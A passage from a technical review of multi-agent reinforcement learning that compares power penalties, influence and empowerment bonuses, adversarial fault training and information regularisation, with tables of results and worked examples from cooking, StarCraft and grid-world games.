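| Hostile agents | Cooperative agents | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
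|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 219 | 258 |
| 2 | 4 | 94 | 205 |
| 3 | 3 | 34 | 189 |
| 6 | 30 | 285 | 295 |
| 18 | 18 | 62 | 233 |

The two larger teams used policies trained in teams of six. The penalty helped most when half of the agents were hostile and made little difference when only a sixth of a large team was hostile.

The penalised agents still used messages. When Piazza and colleagues tested five of them together, the team scored higher with messages than without. This suggests that a moderate penalty can make agents less vulnerable to lies while still letting them use honest information.

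But Blumenkamp and Prorok's teams recovered most of their losses through further training alone, and Piazza and colleagues don't compare CPR with that simpler remedy. They also don't compare penalised and unpenalised teams when every agent is friendly. The results therefore support a gain in robustness, but we can't tell how much of that gain a team could get without the penalty, or how much coordination it loses with the penalty.

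### When the team needs the message

Piazza and colleagues chose these games because each has more than one acceptable solution. The blue agent can open both doors, and the predators can search alone. In the coverage task, Blumenkamp and Prorok's cooperative team scored 63.2 without messages, only slightly less than its 67.1 with them. Relying less on messages reduces performance relatively little in such games.

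Lin and colleagues also used a game in which messages are indispensable. Two agents each see a different picture and must work out which of ten categories the other's picture belongs to. Without messages, they did about as well as random guessing. A listener that can learn its destination only from a speaker depends on messages in the same way.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point. An agent that always follows its partner's message earns 1 point if the message is honest and 0 if it is false. An agent that ignores the message and guesses earns 0.1 points on average in either case. If we subtract power multiplied by a weight w, following the message is worth 1 − w and guessing is still worth 0.1.

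The agent therefore follows the message as long as w is below 0.9, which corresponds to λ = 9 in Piazza and colleagues' formula. In that range, the penalty lowers the agent's training reward but doesn't change its behaviour, so a false message does as much damage as it would without the penalty. Above 0.9, the agent ignores the message and the team loses nine tenths of its task reward. Following the message only some of the time wouldn't help, because the penalised return would lie between the returns for always following it and never following it.

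Singh and colleagues' traffic game is a less artificial example, in which cars that can't see each other must cross a junction without colliding. In the medium version, cars succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time with messages and 3.4 per cent without. If we treat the success rate as the reward and assume that hostile messages always cause a collision, the cars would ignore messages only at a weight above 0.96, or λ of about 25. They would then collide in almost every episode anyway. To make the cars less dependent on messages, a designer would first have to give them another source of information, such as a sensor that detects nearby traffic.

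## Rewarding influence and empowerment instead

A power penalty encourages agents to depend on each other less, but some jobs require them to respond to each other more. Two agents carrying a table, for example, must each adjust to the other's steps. Some researchers therefore add a bonus for influence or empowerment to the training reward, the opposite of Li and Dennis's approach. Their experiments cover more games than those on the power penalty, and most of these researchers report better teamwork.

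### A bonus for changing what a teammate does

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques and colleagues give agent k the following reward at each step:

α · e + β · c

Here e is the reward from the game, c is k's influence on the other agents' actions, and α and β are weights. For a single teammate j, the influence is

c = Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) · log₂ [ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) / p(aⱼ | s) ]

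The sum runs over j's possible actions. The first probability describes how j responds to what k did, and p(aⱼ | s) is the average of j's responses to everything k might have done. The bonus is therefore large when j's response to k's actual action differs greatly from this average.

Suppose k goes left or right equally often, and j goes the same way as k nine times out of ten. Overall, j goes left half the time, but after k has gone left, the probability that j does too is 0.9. The influence of k on j is then 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit if j always followed k, and 0 if j ignored k.

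Averaged over k's own actions, c is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it is a form of effective empowerment with the teammate's choice as the outcome. Rare actions earn the largest rewards. For example, if k stands still nine times out of ten and j always responds differently when k moves, k earns 3.3 bits for each move and 0.15 for each pause.

Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games with five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that pick too many deplete the orchard. Each apple is worth 1 point to the agent that collects it. The table shows the five agents' total reward.

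| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality | 275 | 750 |
| Bonus for influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Bonus for influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Bonus calculated from a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the influence bonus beat training on the agents' own rewards. Each version beat the best earlier method, the inequality penalty, in only one of the two games. That penalty requires agents to see each other's rewards.

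The researchers also trained agents that could see the others' actions but received no bonus for influencing them. These agents improved on the basic method but finished with lower scores than the influence agents, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain.

In one Cleanup run, the bonus led the only agent that received it to stand still unless it was going after an apple. When it moved, a teammate could infer that there was an apple outside the teammate's own field of view. When it stood still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

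In the version with messages, an agent's bonus depends on how much its message changes what the others do next. The listeners choose their actions to maximise the game's reward alone, so they have no reason to respond to a message that doesn't help them. In Cleanup, messages worked best when the part of the agent that chose them received only the influence bonus. Across 100 training set-ups for each game, the more messages influenced an agent, the more reward it tended to collect, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

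Jaques and colleagues note that this may depend on repeated play, because a speaker that lies will lose its influence as the listeners learn to ignore it. A listener that has finished learning cannot learn to ignore a liar, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish senders did their damage while the receivers' policies stayed fixed.

A simpler game shows an advantage of the influence bonus over a power penalty. One agent is shut in a box, and another can either open the box or keep eating apples, which never run out. Agents trained on their own reward never opened the box, but agents with the influence bonus opened it in 88 per cent of episodes. A power penalty gives an agent no reason to open the box, because an agent whose policy is already to leave its partner inside has no adversarial power over that partner.

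In a team with a shared reward, however, the agent would open the box anyway, because the second agent's apples would count towards its own score. The main results have the same problem. Agents do badly in Cleanup and Harvest partly because each pursues only its own reward, and a shared reward removes that cause without any bonus. Jaques and colleagues found that agents which gave weight to each other's rewards also earned more in total, although in Cleanup every such team that scored above 20 points had at least one agent that earned nothing.

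The study therefore shows that rewarding influence can help self-interested agents cooperate, but not how much the bonus would help agents that already share a reward.

### Transfer and joint empowerment

The influence bonus has a drawback for agents that have nearly finished learning. An agent earns it only by varying its actions, but the best policy often takes the same action every time in a given situation. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, avoid this by rewarding the influence an agent could have. Their version of transfer empowerment from agent k to agent j is

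Eₖ→ⱼ(s) = max I(Aₖ,ₜ ; Aⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | s)

The maximum is over all policies that k might follow. If j would copy whatever k did, the transfer empowerment is 1 bit even if k always goes left, whereas k's influence bonus would be 0. Agents can therefore keep a fixed routine and still earn the empowerment bonus, as long as they would react if one of them departed from it.

The aim is to stop agents that train together from relying on the actions they expect instead of watching what the others do.

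The same study also proposes joint empowerment, which treats the whole team as one agent:

E_joint(s) = max I(A₁,ₜ, …, A_N,ₜ ; Sₜ₊₁ | s)

Joint empowerment is the most information that all the agents' actions together can carry into the next state. It needs only one calculation for the team, whereas transfer empowerment needs one for each ordered pair of agents. But unlike transfer empowerment, it can be positive even when the agents have no effect on each other. For example, if two agents each control their own lamp, their joint empowerment is 2 bits.

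Both this study and the later one by van der Heiden and colleagues (2022) used a game with a speaker and a listener. Only the speaker observes which landmark is the target, and it sends symbols to guide the listener there. Both agents receive the same reward. The easy version has as many symbols as landmarks, so each landmark can have its own symbol. The harder versions have six landmarks and five symbols, so the speaker does better to send directions such as "left" or "stop". The table shows the listener's average distance from the target, where lower is better. MADDPG, the algorithm in the first column, receives no bonus.

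| Version of the game | MADDPG | Influence bonus | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: three landmarks | 0.133 | 0.290 | 0.120 |
| 2020: six landmarks and obstacles | 0.260 | 0.360 | 0.072 |
| 2022: three landmarks | 0.221 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 2022: six landmarks | 0.440 | 0.949 | 0.460 |
| 2022: six landmarks and obstacles | 0.520 | 1.076 | 0.440 |

Transfer empowerment helped in both versions with obstacles. In the 2020 results, it raised the share of episodes in which the listener reached the target from 40.5 to 61.1 per cent and cut obstacle hits from 49.4 to 31.1 per cent. In the easy version, it made little difference in the 2020 results and nearly doubled the distance in the 2022 results. The researchers suggest that an extra incentive can interfere when a simple strategy is easy to find.

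The numbers warrant some caution because the 2022 learning curves average only three training runs, and neither study reports how much the final scores varied between runs. One of the 2020 figures also looks odd. With transfer empowerment, the listener was closer to the target on average in the hard version than in the easy one, but reached the target much less often.

The comparison with the influence bonus may be unfair as well. In 2022, van der Heiden and colleagues added transfer empowerment to MADDPG, which uses all the agents' observations during training, but trained the influence agents with a decentralised method. Some of the difference in results could come from the training methods.

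Joint empowerment did best in a game where three agents must each move to a different landmark without colliding:

| Training | Successful episodes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 80.5% | 53.3% |
| Influence bonus | 61.9% | 70.3% |
| Transfer empowerment | 89.9% | 43.3% |
| Joint empowerment | 95.9% | 13.3% |

In a driving simulation with three cars, a bonus for joint empowerment cut collisions from 12.7 to 5.6 per cent on roads with junctions and from 31.9 to 12.4 per cent on roads with obstacles. The cars gave way earlier and left each other more space. Crowded cars have little room to manoeuvre, so their joint empowerment is low, and the bonus rewards them for keeping apart.

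A power penalty might well have the same effect here, since a car can ram another in a single step only if the two are close. So rewarding the team's empowerment and penalising its members' power over each other do not always conflict.

These results concern coordination, because van der Heiden and colleagues measured task performance with the usual partners. They argue that higher training scores are also a sign of robustness, since every agent's partners change as they learn. But they did not replace a trained partner or disturb its actions in either study, and they leave unfamiliar partners to future work.

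Transfer empowerment may not protect against a hostile partner. In 2022, the researchers sent trained listeners the same symbol for several steps. With transfer empowerment, each symbol moved the listener steadily in one direction or made it wait, and the researchers describe the speaker's control as nearly perfect. In the version with obstacles, the listener senses only its own speed and the speaker's symbols, so a hostile speaker could send it into an obstacle.

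### Empowering a whole team

Empowerment can also replace a task reward. In *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents* (2017), Clements and Polani proposed team empowerment for cooperating agents and tried it in a simple simulation of Ultimate Frisbee, a sport in which players pass a disc. They report that the players showed recognisable team behaviour without being programmed with tactics for the game.

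This result is useful to designers who don't know in advance what good play looks like, because computer players usually need hand-written rules about tactics. But behaviour that resembles teamwork doesn't necessarily win more points, so for a team that already has a task reward, we would still need to know whether adding team empowerment raises the score.

Whose empowerment the agents increase also matters. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes a simulated flock in which 99 agents acted to increase the empowerment of one leader. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew in the opposite direction to the others, which lined up with each other and gave up their freedom of direction. Rewarding agents for empowering a teammate can concentrate control in one member, the outcome Li and Dennis wanted to avoid.

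### Rewarding only the influence that helps

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in ways that don't help them. An agent that blocks a corridor changes what its teammate does next, and the basic formula rewards this just as much as a helpful signal. Several newer methods are designed to separate helpful from unhelpful influence by accounting for its results.

*PIMAEX* (2025) gives an agent a bonus based partly on its influence on a teammate multiplied by the reward the teammate then receives. If the influence is 0.5 bits, this part of the bonus is 1 before weighting when the teammate gains 2 points, and −1 when the teammate loses 2 points. The bonus can also include the influence by itself and the long-term value of being influenced.

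*CARGO* (2026) uses a similar idea for cooperative driving, but judges the result by its value to the team. It estimates how much one car's action changed what a second car did. It then compares the team's expected return after the second car's action with the average over the actions the second car's policy might have chosen, keeping every other car's actions fixed. A car that slowed down to let another merge would get a bonus if the merge helped the team, and a car that forced another into a bad swerve would get a penalty.

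According to *MAGIC* (2026), earlier influence bonuses either reward correlation and immediate responses or fail to distinguish useful effects from harmful ones. It contrasts them with PMIC, a 2022 method that increases the mutual information between agents in high-return episodes and reduces it in low-return ones. A team trained this way should keep the ways of responding to each other that accompanied high returns.

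Other methods reward influence on the surroundings instead of on teammates' decisions. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures this influence by comparing the change a joint action produces with the change expected if one agent acted at random. It gives more weight to parts of the state that the agents have repeatedly changed together, so that in a box-pushing task they keep pushing the same box instead of each trying a different one. The bonus must also leave out parts of the state that need no coordination, because the agents put too little effort into the boxes when it covered everything, including their own positions.

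*Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an influence bonus to the team's shared reward. The bonus covers only the parts of the state that respond directly to an agent's action, and measures how far the action changed them compared with what the agent's policy would do on average. This helps separate the agent's own effect from changes that would have happened anyway.

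Judging influence by its results deals with the blocked corridor, but it doesn't reduce adversarial power, which depends on what an agent's influence could lead to. A speaker that always gives correct directions earns the full bonus under *PIMAEX* or *CARGO*, and the more faithfully the listener follows them, the more damage one false direction could do.

### Where the two approaches agree and conflict

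Two small games illustrate the relationship. In the first, a leader chooses left or right, and a follower sees the choice before making its own. Each scores 1 point if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The follower can copy the leader, or always go left and count on the leader to do the same.

In the second game, a speaker knows which of two equally likely targets is correct and sends the listener a message. Both score 1 point if the listener picks the correct target. The listener can obey the message or guess. The table shows how much influence and power each policy gives the partner. Influence means the potential influence that transfer empowerment measures. The last column subtracts λ times the partner's power.

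| Policy | Task reward | Partner's influence | Partner's adversarial power | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower copies | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 |
| Follower always goes left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Listener obeys | 1 | 1 bit | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Listener guesses | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the same-side game, any power penalty favours copying the partner, because a follower that copies still scores the point if the partner unexpectedly goes right, while one that always goes left loses it. A bonus for transfer empowerment also favours copying. Training on task reward alone favours neither policy, because both earn 1 point as long as the partner keeps going left.

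A penalty on adversarial power can thus make agents attend more to each other, as van der Heiden and colleagues intend. A penalty on influence over decisions would make them attend less to each other and favour the follower that always goes left, which is the more fragile of the two policies.

Penalising power and rewarding influence conflict in the speaker-and-listener game. Without the message, the listener can only guess, as in Lin and colleagues' picture game. Under the power penalty, obeying the message beats guessing only while λ is below 0.5, whereas a bonus for influence always favours obeying.

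The difference comes from what the agent learns from its partner. The follower sees the action it needs to match, so if the partner deviates, that only changes which side is correct. But the listener receives a report about something it can't see, so a false report leads it to the wrong target.

If the listener had its own sensor that picked the right target 80 per cent of the time, it could score 0.8 without the speaker. It would then stop obeying the speaker once λ exceeded 0.2. The sensor reduces the reward lost by ignoring the speaker, but with honest messages the team would still lose a fifth of its reward.

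A designer could also use both terms at once, giving the team β points for each bit of transfer empowerment and deducting λ points for each unit of adversarial power. In the same-side game, copying is worth 1 + β and always going left is worth 1 − λ, so both terms favour copying. In the other game, obeying is worth 1 + β − λ and guessing is worth 0.5, so the listener obeys as long as λ is below 0.5 + β.

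The bonus in that case cancels part of the penalty. With β and λ both at 0.4, the listener has the same reason to obey as it would if both were zero, and is equally exposed to a false message. The combination would make most sense in teams whose members can observe each other directly. No published experiment appears to have tested it.

The result also depends on which agent receives the bonus. Jaques and colleagues normally give it to the agent that exerts the influence, so it wouldn't make a listener more likely to obey. Van der Heiden and colleagues also reward the agents for being responsive.

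### Empowering one person at another's expense

The leader of the simulated flock gained control while the other agents gave theirs up. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar effect with an AI assistant that helps one user while a bystander pursues its own goals. The setting differs from a cooperative team with a shared reward because the assistant receives nothing when the bystander succeeds. The results still show what can happen when training rewards one party's empowerment and ignores everyone else's.

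The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds containing walls, movable boxes and the three agents. The simulated user and bystander each walk to their own goal, earn a point and receive a new goal. The assistant can clear boxes out of the user's way. One version of the assistant trains to increase the user's empowerment, while the other works out the user's goal and helps the user reach it.

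Yang and colleagues count a layout as disempowering if the bystander has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. The table shows how often this happened in four sets of 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
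| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference when the assistant could move any box, but no significant difference when it had to walk up to the boxes. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the difference must come from what the assistants learned to do.

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards its goal and then standing on the goal. In one layout the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because the user never needed to go to that corner. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so when it moved near the user.

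Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that infers the user's goal treats the bystander as a disturbance and so freezes it. An assistant rewarded for empowerment gains less by stopping the bystander, because the empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

The percentages don't show how much the bystander lost, because the definition counts any reduction. The measure is also rough. The program picks an agent's first action, lets everyone move at random for two more steps, and checks how much the first action reveals about where the agent ends up. This captures short-term control over movement, not the ability to carry out a longer plan.

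The researchers then added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective, with the same weight as the user's. They tested this on a separate set of 110 layouts in which agents had to fetch a key before they could enter their goal. An assistant with only the user's empowerment in its objective disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

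Yang and colleagues credit this idea to van der Heiden and colleagues and also call it joint empowerment, but the two measures differ. Suppose two people each have a switch that toggles the same lamp. If both flip at random, neither can control the lamp on their own, so their separate empowerments sum to 0. Together they have 1 bit, because they can agree on whether the lamp should be on. The results for one measure therefore don't carry over to the other.

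The combined objective also requires someone to decide how much weight to give the bystander's empowerment relative to the user's, and the researchers point out that there is no correct weight. In a cooperative team, the shared reward determines this weighting for everything that affects the score during training, but not for backup options such as the unlocked door between the two cooks. A bonus for one agent's empowerment could still lead the team to take away another agent's backup options.

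## Training against faulty teammates, and other penalties

The simplest way to prepare agents for failing teammates without measuring power is to make teammates fail during training and let the agents learn from the lost reward, as SBPR does. This worked almost as well as PRIM's penalty in Li and Dennis's ordinary kitchen, but not in the Explosion version, where random attacks seldom hit the few dangerous moments. Newer methods choose more carefully when to attack, or make agents react less to each other, and a power penalty is only worth using if it does better than these methods.

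### A switcher that picks the moment

In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) add two learners, the Switcher and the Adversary, to an existing training algorithm and call the combination MARTA. At each step, the Switcher decides which agent, if any, should fail. If it picks one, the Adversary chooses that agent's action, either at random or in the way it has learned does the most damage. The other agents follow their own policies and learn from the result.

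The Switcher's reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a fixed penalty c whenever it triggers a failure. It therefore triggers one only if the team would lose more than c. Suppose a helper beside the pot could spoil a soup worth 20 points. If c is 5, the Switcher gains 15 by making the helper fail, so it takes every such opportunity, but if c is 25, it would lose 5, so it doesn't trigger the failure.

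Adversarial power measures the loss from one worst-case action, so MARTA concentrates on the states where PRIM's penalty would be largest. But c is a threshold, whereas λ is a weight, so at λ = 0.25 PRIM subtracts 5 points from the cook for being exposed to the helper, while MARTA subtracts either the full 20 or nothing. In the Explosion kitchen, the Switcher could learn to attack at the few steps where a wrong ingredient is disastrous, which would solve SBPR's problem with rare attacks. It might also bring back SBPR's opposite problem, that teams cooked poorly when the attacks were effective from the start.

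If c is close to zero, the Switcher can gain from causing failures everywhere, which Mguni and colleagues warn makes agents too cautious. They also offer a version that limits the number of failures, for designers who can't easily choose c. After each step, a failure ends with a fixed probability. The values they list for this probability, from 0.5 to 0.95, give an average length of one to two steps, which is much shorter than a permanent breakdown unless the Switcher keeps picking the same agent.

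### What MARTA's gains are relative to

MARTA's percentages compare a base algorithm with MARTA to the same algorithm without it, with both facing faults during the test. The base algorithms below, QMIX and VDN, estimate the team's return by combining a separate estimate for each agent. In Level-Based Foraging, agents must work together to pick up food too heavy for one of them. In SimpleTag, several pursuers chase a runner. SMAC is a set of battles from the computer game StarCraft.

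| Game | Base algorithm | Return without MARTA | Return with MARTA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC, 3 agents | VDN | 2.57 ± 3.14 | 5.57 ± 1.74 | 116.7% |
| SMAC, 3 agents | QMIX | 1.14 ± 0.53 | 2.45 ± 0.46 | 114.9% |
| SMAC, 8 agents | QMIX | 4.18 ± 0.36 | 4.57 ± 0.45 | 9.3% |
| Level-Based Foraging | QMIX | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 44.6% |
| Level-Based Foraging | VDN | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 3.2% |
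| SimpleTag | QMIX | 395 ± 15 | 480 ± 26 | 21.4% |

Each figure averages only three training runs. The largest gain is the least certain, because the standard deviation without MARTA was larger than the average. In the foraging game, VDN without MARTA scored 0.94 even though its faults were twice as frequent as QMIX's, so replacing QMIX with VDN would have helped about as much as adding MARTA. The gain in SMAC was much smaller with eight agents than with three, which fits the researchers' point that one failure matters more in a small team.

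The timing of failures seems to matter. When Mguni and colleagues replaced the Switcher with random timing in SimpleTag, the agents learned much less from the failures. *Learning to Contest* (2026) reports a related result for teammates that free-ride instead of breaking down. Three ways of training against an exploiter that keeps learning worked equally well, and all left less room for free-riding than training against an exploiter with fixed behaviour.

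MARTA also did better in SimpleTag than M3DDPG, which trains each agent as if all the others were working against it. MARTA did about as well as EIR, a method for coping with teammates that may be hostile, when the same agent was always the faulty one, and better than EIR when any agent could fail at any step.

All these tests include faults, so they measure robustness but don't measure how much reward a MARTA team gives up when every agent is working. With PRIM, that loss was about a tenth.

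### Better settings without an adversary

Ordinary tuning can provide some of the same benefit. Li and colleagues varied 15 training settings one at a time in their 2025 study of robustness. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings had a stronger effect than the choice among the three algorithms.

Teams generally did better when the value function learned faster than the policy, and when the networks used the Leaky ReLU activation function. Keeping the best version of a team found during training, instead of the last one, also helped, because robustness kept changing after the task reward had levelled off. Sharing one network among all agents usually made results worse, especially in traffic and power grids, where agents at different points need different strategies. More exploration helped the two algorithms related to PPO.

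The study also measures resilience, the return a team earns after a disturbance ends, starting from the state the disturbance left. Adversarial power is closer to resilience than to robustness because it covers only one deviation and its aftermath.

The best settings for each task raised ordinary task reward by 52.6 per cent over the default settings, robustness by 34.8 per cent and resilience by 60.3 per cent. The same settings also improved ERNIE, a robustness training method, by between 66 and 89 per cent on the three measures. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings using the same scores they report, so the gains should be smaller on a new task. Even so, tuning improved both coordination and robustness, whereas PRIM improved one but reduced the other. A comparison that tunes the penalised team more carefully than the ordinary one would overstate the penalty's benefit.

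Li and colleagues also found that protection against one kind of fault doesn't carry over to others. Teams that coped well with disturbed actions could still fail when their observations were disturbed. SBPR, PRIM and MARTA all prepare an agent for a teammate's wrong actions, so a cook trained with any of them might cope with a partner's mistake with a tomato but still go wrong when its own sensor misreads the pot.

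### Finding the members whose failure hurts most

The designer of a large team may first want to find its single points of failure. If 100 out of 1,000 agents could fail, there are more than 10¹³⁹ possible groups of failing agents, too many to test. In *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) estimate the damage instead of testing every group.

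They start with records of the team working normally and train a value function that predicts each agent's return under the worst behaviour of the failed agents. The prediction depends on whether the agent has failed and on what share of the team has failed. They can then build the most damaging group one agent at a time, without simulating the failure of every candidate group.

In 17 of 18 tests, the method found more damaging groups of agents than five alternatives did, including random choice and picking the agents with the most neighbours. In a simulated battle with 144 agents, the team scored 731 on average when 18 randomly chosen agents turned hostile, but 505 when the method chose the 18. Its predictions of damage correlated with the damage that the researchers measured by running the failures, at 0.97 in the battle game and 0.91 in a taxi game.

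The most important agents in the battle were those near the enemy, and in the taxi game they were those near the centre, where most passengers were. A failed agent also harmed its neighbours. For example, one faulty taxi could keep others from reaching the centre.

This is in effect a map of power across a team, although it covers failures that last a whole episode instead of one step. Li and Dennis's penalty averages over teammates, which hides the problem when a few agents hold most of the power, as it did in the Coin Division game. With a map, the designer could also target the remedy, by keeping a spare taxi near the centre or training the team mainly against failures there, and leave the rest of the team's behaviour unchanged.

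### Making agents react less to what they see

When a teammate fails, its odd behaviour changes what the other agents observe, and they may respond badly. One remedy is to make each agent's actions depend less on its observations. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) describes a way to do this for a single agent by limiting the mutual information between states and actions, so the agent has to ignore details that hardly affect its reward.

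*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) applies a similar penalty to teams, under the name MIR3. The training reward becomes

r − λ · I(h; a)

Here h is the history of what the agents have observed and done, and a is their next action. The penalty is zero for an agent that does the same thing whatever it sees, and highest for one that responds differently to every situation.

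This differs from limiting power, as three earlier examples show:

| Behaviour | Information from history to action | A teammate's adversarial power |
|---|---|---|
| Worker repeats one movement on the assembly line | 0 | 12 items over a shift |
| Follower copies a leader who goes left or right equally often | 1 bit | 0 |
| Listener obeys the speaker | 1 bit | 1 point |

MIR3 would not change the assembly line, even though any worker can stop it. It would penalise the follower for copying, which is harmless, as heavily as it penalises the listener for obeying. A power penalty would never discourage the follower from copying, but under MIR3 the follower would copy less reliably as λ increased. With λ at half a point per bit, the follower would do best to match the leader 80 per cent of the time, and at 1 point per bit, about 67 per cent.

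The paper's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out the assembly line either. It gives a lower bound on the sum of the team's normal performance and its performance under attack, and a team can raise that sum by improving only its normal performance.

MIR3 nevertheless worked well when the danger was that agents would follow a hostile teammate. The researchers trained teams for six StarCraft battles without an adversary, then replaced one agent with an adversary trained to make the team lose. With the adversary on the team, ordinary agents advanced without shooting and died, while MIR3 agents kept concentrating their fire. MIR3 teams also performed better against the adversary than teams trained with four methods that do prepare for adversaries, including M3DDPG and ERNIE. In a test where ten real robots had to gather in one place, MIR3 earned 14.29 per cent more reward than the best of those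 methods.

The penalty also added only about 3 per cent to the training time in the simulated version of the robot task, whereas the methods with adversaries took at least two and a half times as long as ordinary training. A small penalty slightly improved normal performance. But in the battle where the researchers varied λ, both normal and robust performance collapsed once λ exceeded 0.0005, because the agents could no longer use what they saw.

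Two details limit how far this applies to small teams. First, a hostile agent made the StarCraft battles unwinnable, so the researchers gave each team extra agents. Making agents less reactive can't make up for missing workers. Second, the researchers expect MIR3 to do worse than direct adversarial training when only a few failures are possible, as is the case with two cooks.

### Penalising conflicts directly

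A designer can also penalise a specific kind of poor coordination. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) does this in a game where agents choose tasks on a grid, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents pick the same task, the nearest one keeps it and the others wait one step.

In a version with 5 agents and 12 tasks, the researchers subtracted 1 point from the training reward for every agent that lost such a conflict. They compared teams trained with and without the penalty on task reward alone, with five training runs each. The conflict rate fell by 22.4 per cent with FDQN, an algorithm developed earlier by Cardei and Doryab, by 11.7 per cent with QMIX, and by 3.8 per cent with IQL, in which each agent learns on its own. Task return changed by less than 0.4 per cent in every case. The choice of algorithm affected conflicts more than the penalty did, since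 the IQL team still had about three times the conflict rate of the FDQN team.

A penalty can change how agents work together without visibly affecting the score, probably because losing a conflict delays an agent by only one step, while travelling and working take much longer. Across nine versions of the game, Cardei and colleagues found 121 pairs of algorithms whose returns differed by no more than 1 per cent. In 31 of these pairs, one team had at least twice as many conflicts as the other.

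Return alone can therefore fail to show differences in coordination, just as it failed to show the danger in the Explosion kitchen. Counting conflicts alone would be no better. In a warehouse game, robots trained with MAPPO rarely blocked each other but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode. Robots trained with IPPO, a version in which each agent learns independently, blocked each other far more often but made 2.7 deliveries. Low power can be equally misleading, because a team that never delivers soup has no deliveries for a hostile teammate to disrupt.

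The conflict experiment didn't include failing teammates, so it doesn't show whether fewer conflicts make a team more robust. Conflicts are easy to count because they happen during normal work, while power is harder to measure because it concerns actions that teammates normally never take.

### No shared test with PRIM

The experiments on MARTA and MIR3 don't include PRIM, and there appears to be no study that compares it with either of them on the same tasks. A paper by Lauffer and colleagues shares a co-author with the work on PRIM, but it proposes another form of adversarial training. Each adversary gets a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary is rewarded only for scoring well with its manipulator, and the manipulator steers it towards habits that will cause trouble for the agent under test.

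The closest comparison is still Li and Dennis's own test of PRIM against SBPR. The Explosion kitchen, where the penalty had its clearest advantage, would be a good place to test whether it still helps when MARTA's Switcher chooses the timing of failures.

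## Choosing what to penalise and how strongly

PRIM subtracts λ times the damage that a teammate could do with one worst-case action, averaged over teammates. Li and Dennis offer this as a practical measure and make no claim about how designers ought to define power. A designer could change the weight, the kind and length of failure, how to combine the damage across teammates, or which agents the penalty covers. Some of these changes reverse which of two arrangements receives the smaller penalty.

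### The weight as a price

The larger Attack-Defense game has six actions. Actions A to E run from the boldest to the most cautious. F is the attack, which the table omits because it earns the attacker nothing.

| Action | Points normally | Points under attack | Other player's power | Penalised return | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | 3 − 5λ | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 − 2.5λ | 0.2 to 0.4 |
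| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 − 1.25λ | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5λ | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | above 1 |

Each step down the table reduces normal reward by half a point. Moving from A to B removes 2.5 points of power, so the agent loses 0.2 points of reward per point of power removed. Moving from D to E removes only half a point of power, so the loss is 1 point of reward per point of power. The agent keeps moving down as long as this ratio is below λ. Raising λ from 0.25 to 0.35 therefore doesn't change the agent's choice, but raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 does.

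A weight above 1 makes no sense in this game. D earns as much as E under attack and more otherwise, so an agent that picks E gives up reward without doing any better under attack.

Li and Dennis trained teams at only one λ in each version of the kitchen, but their averages allow a rough estimate of where the penalty starts to favour PRIM's arrangement. In Close-Pot-Far-Pot, PRIM gave up 10.5 points of task reward and cut the power over agent 0 by 131, so its policy has the higher penalised return when

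λ > (104.9 − 94.4) / (217.1 − 86.0) ≈ 0.08

The figures for agent 1 give almost the same answer. In Explosion, the break-even weight is about 0.00008 for agent 0 and 0.00004 for agent 1.

If λ is the chance of a hostile action at each step, 0.08 means an average of more than eight hostile actions per 105-step episode. In Explosion, the break-even rate is only about one hostile action in 130 to 220 episodes.

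These figures are arithmetic on finished policies. Teams trained at λ = 0.1 might settle on a different arrangement, or fail to find PRIM's.

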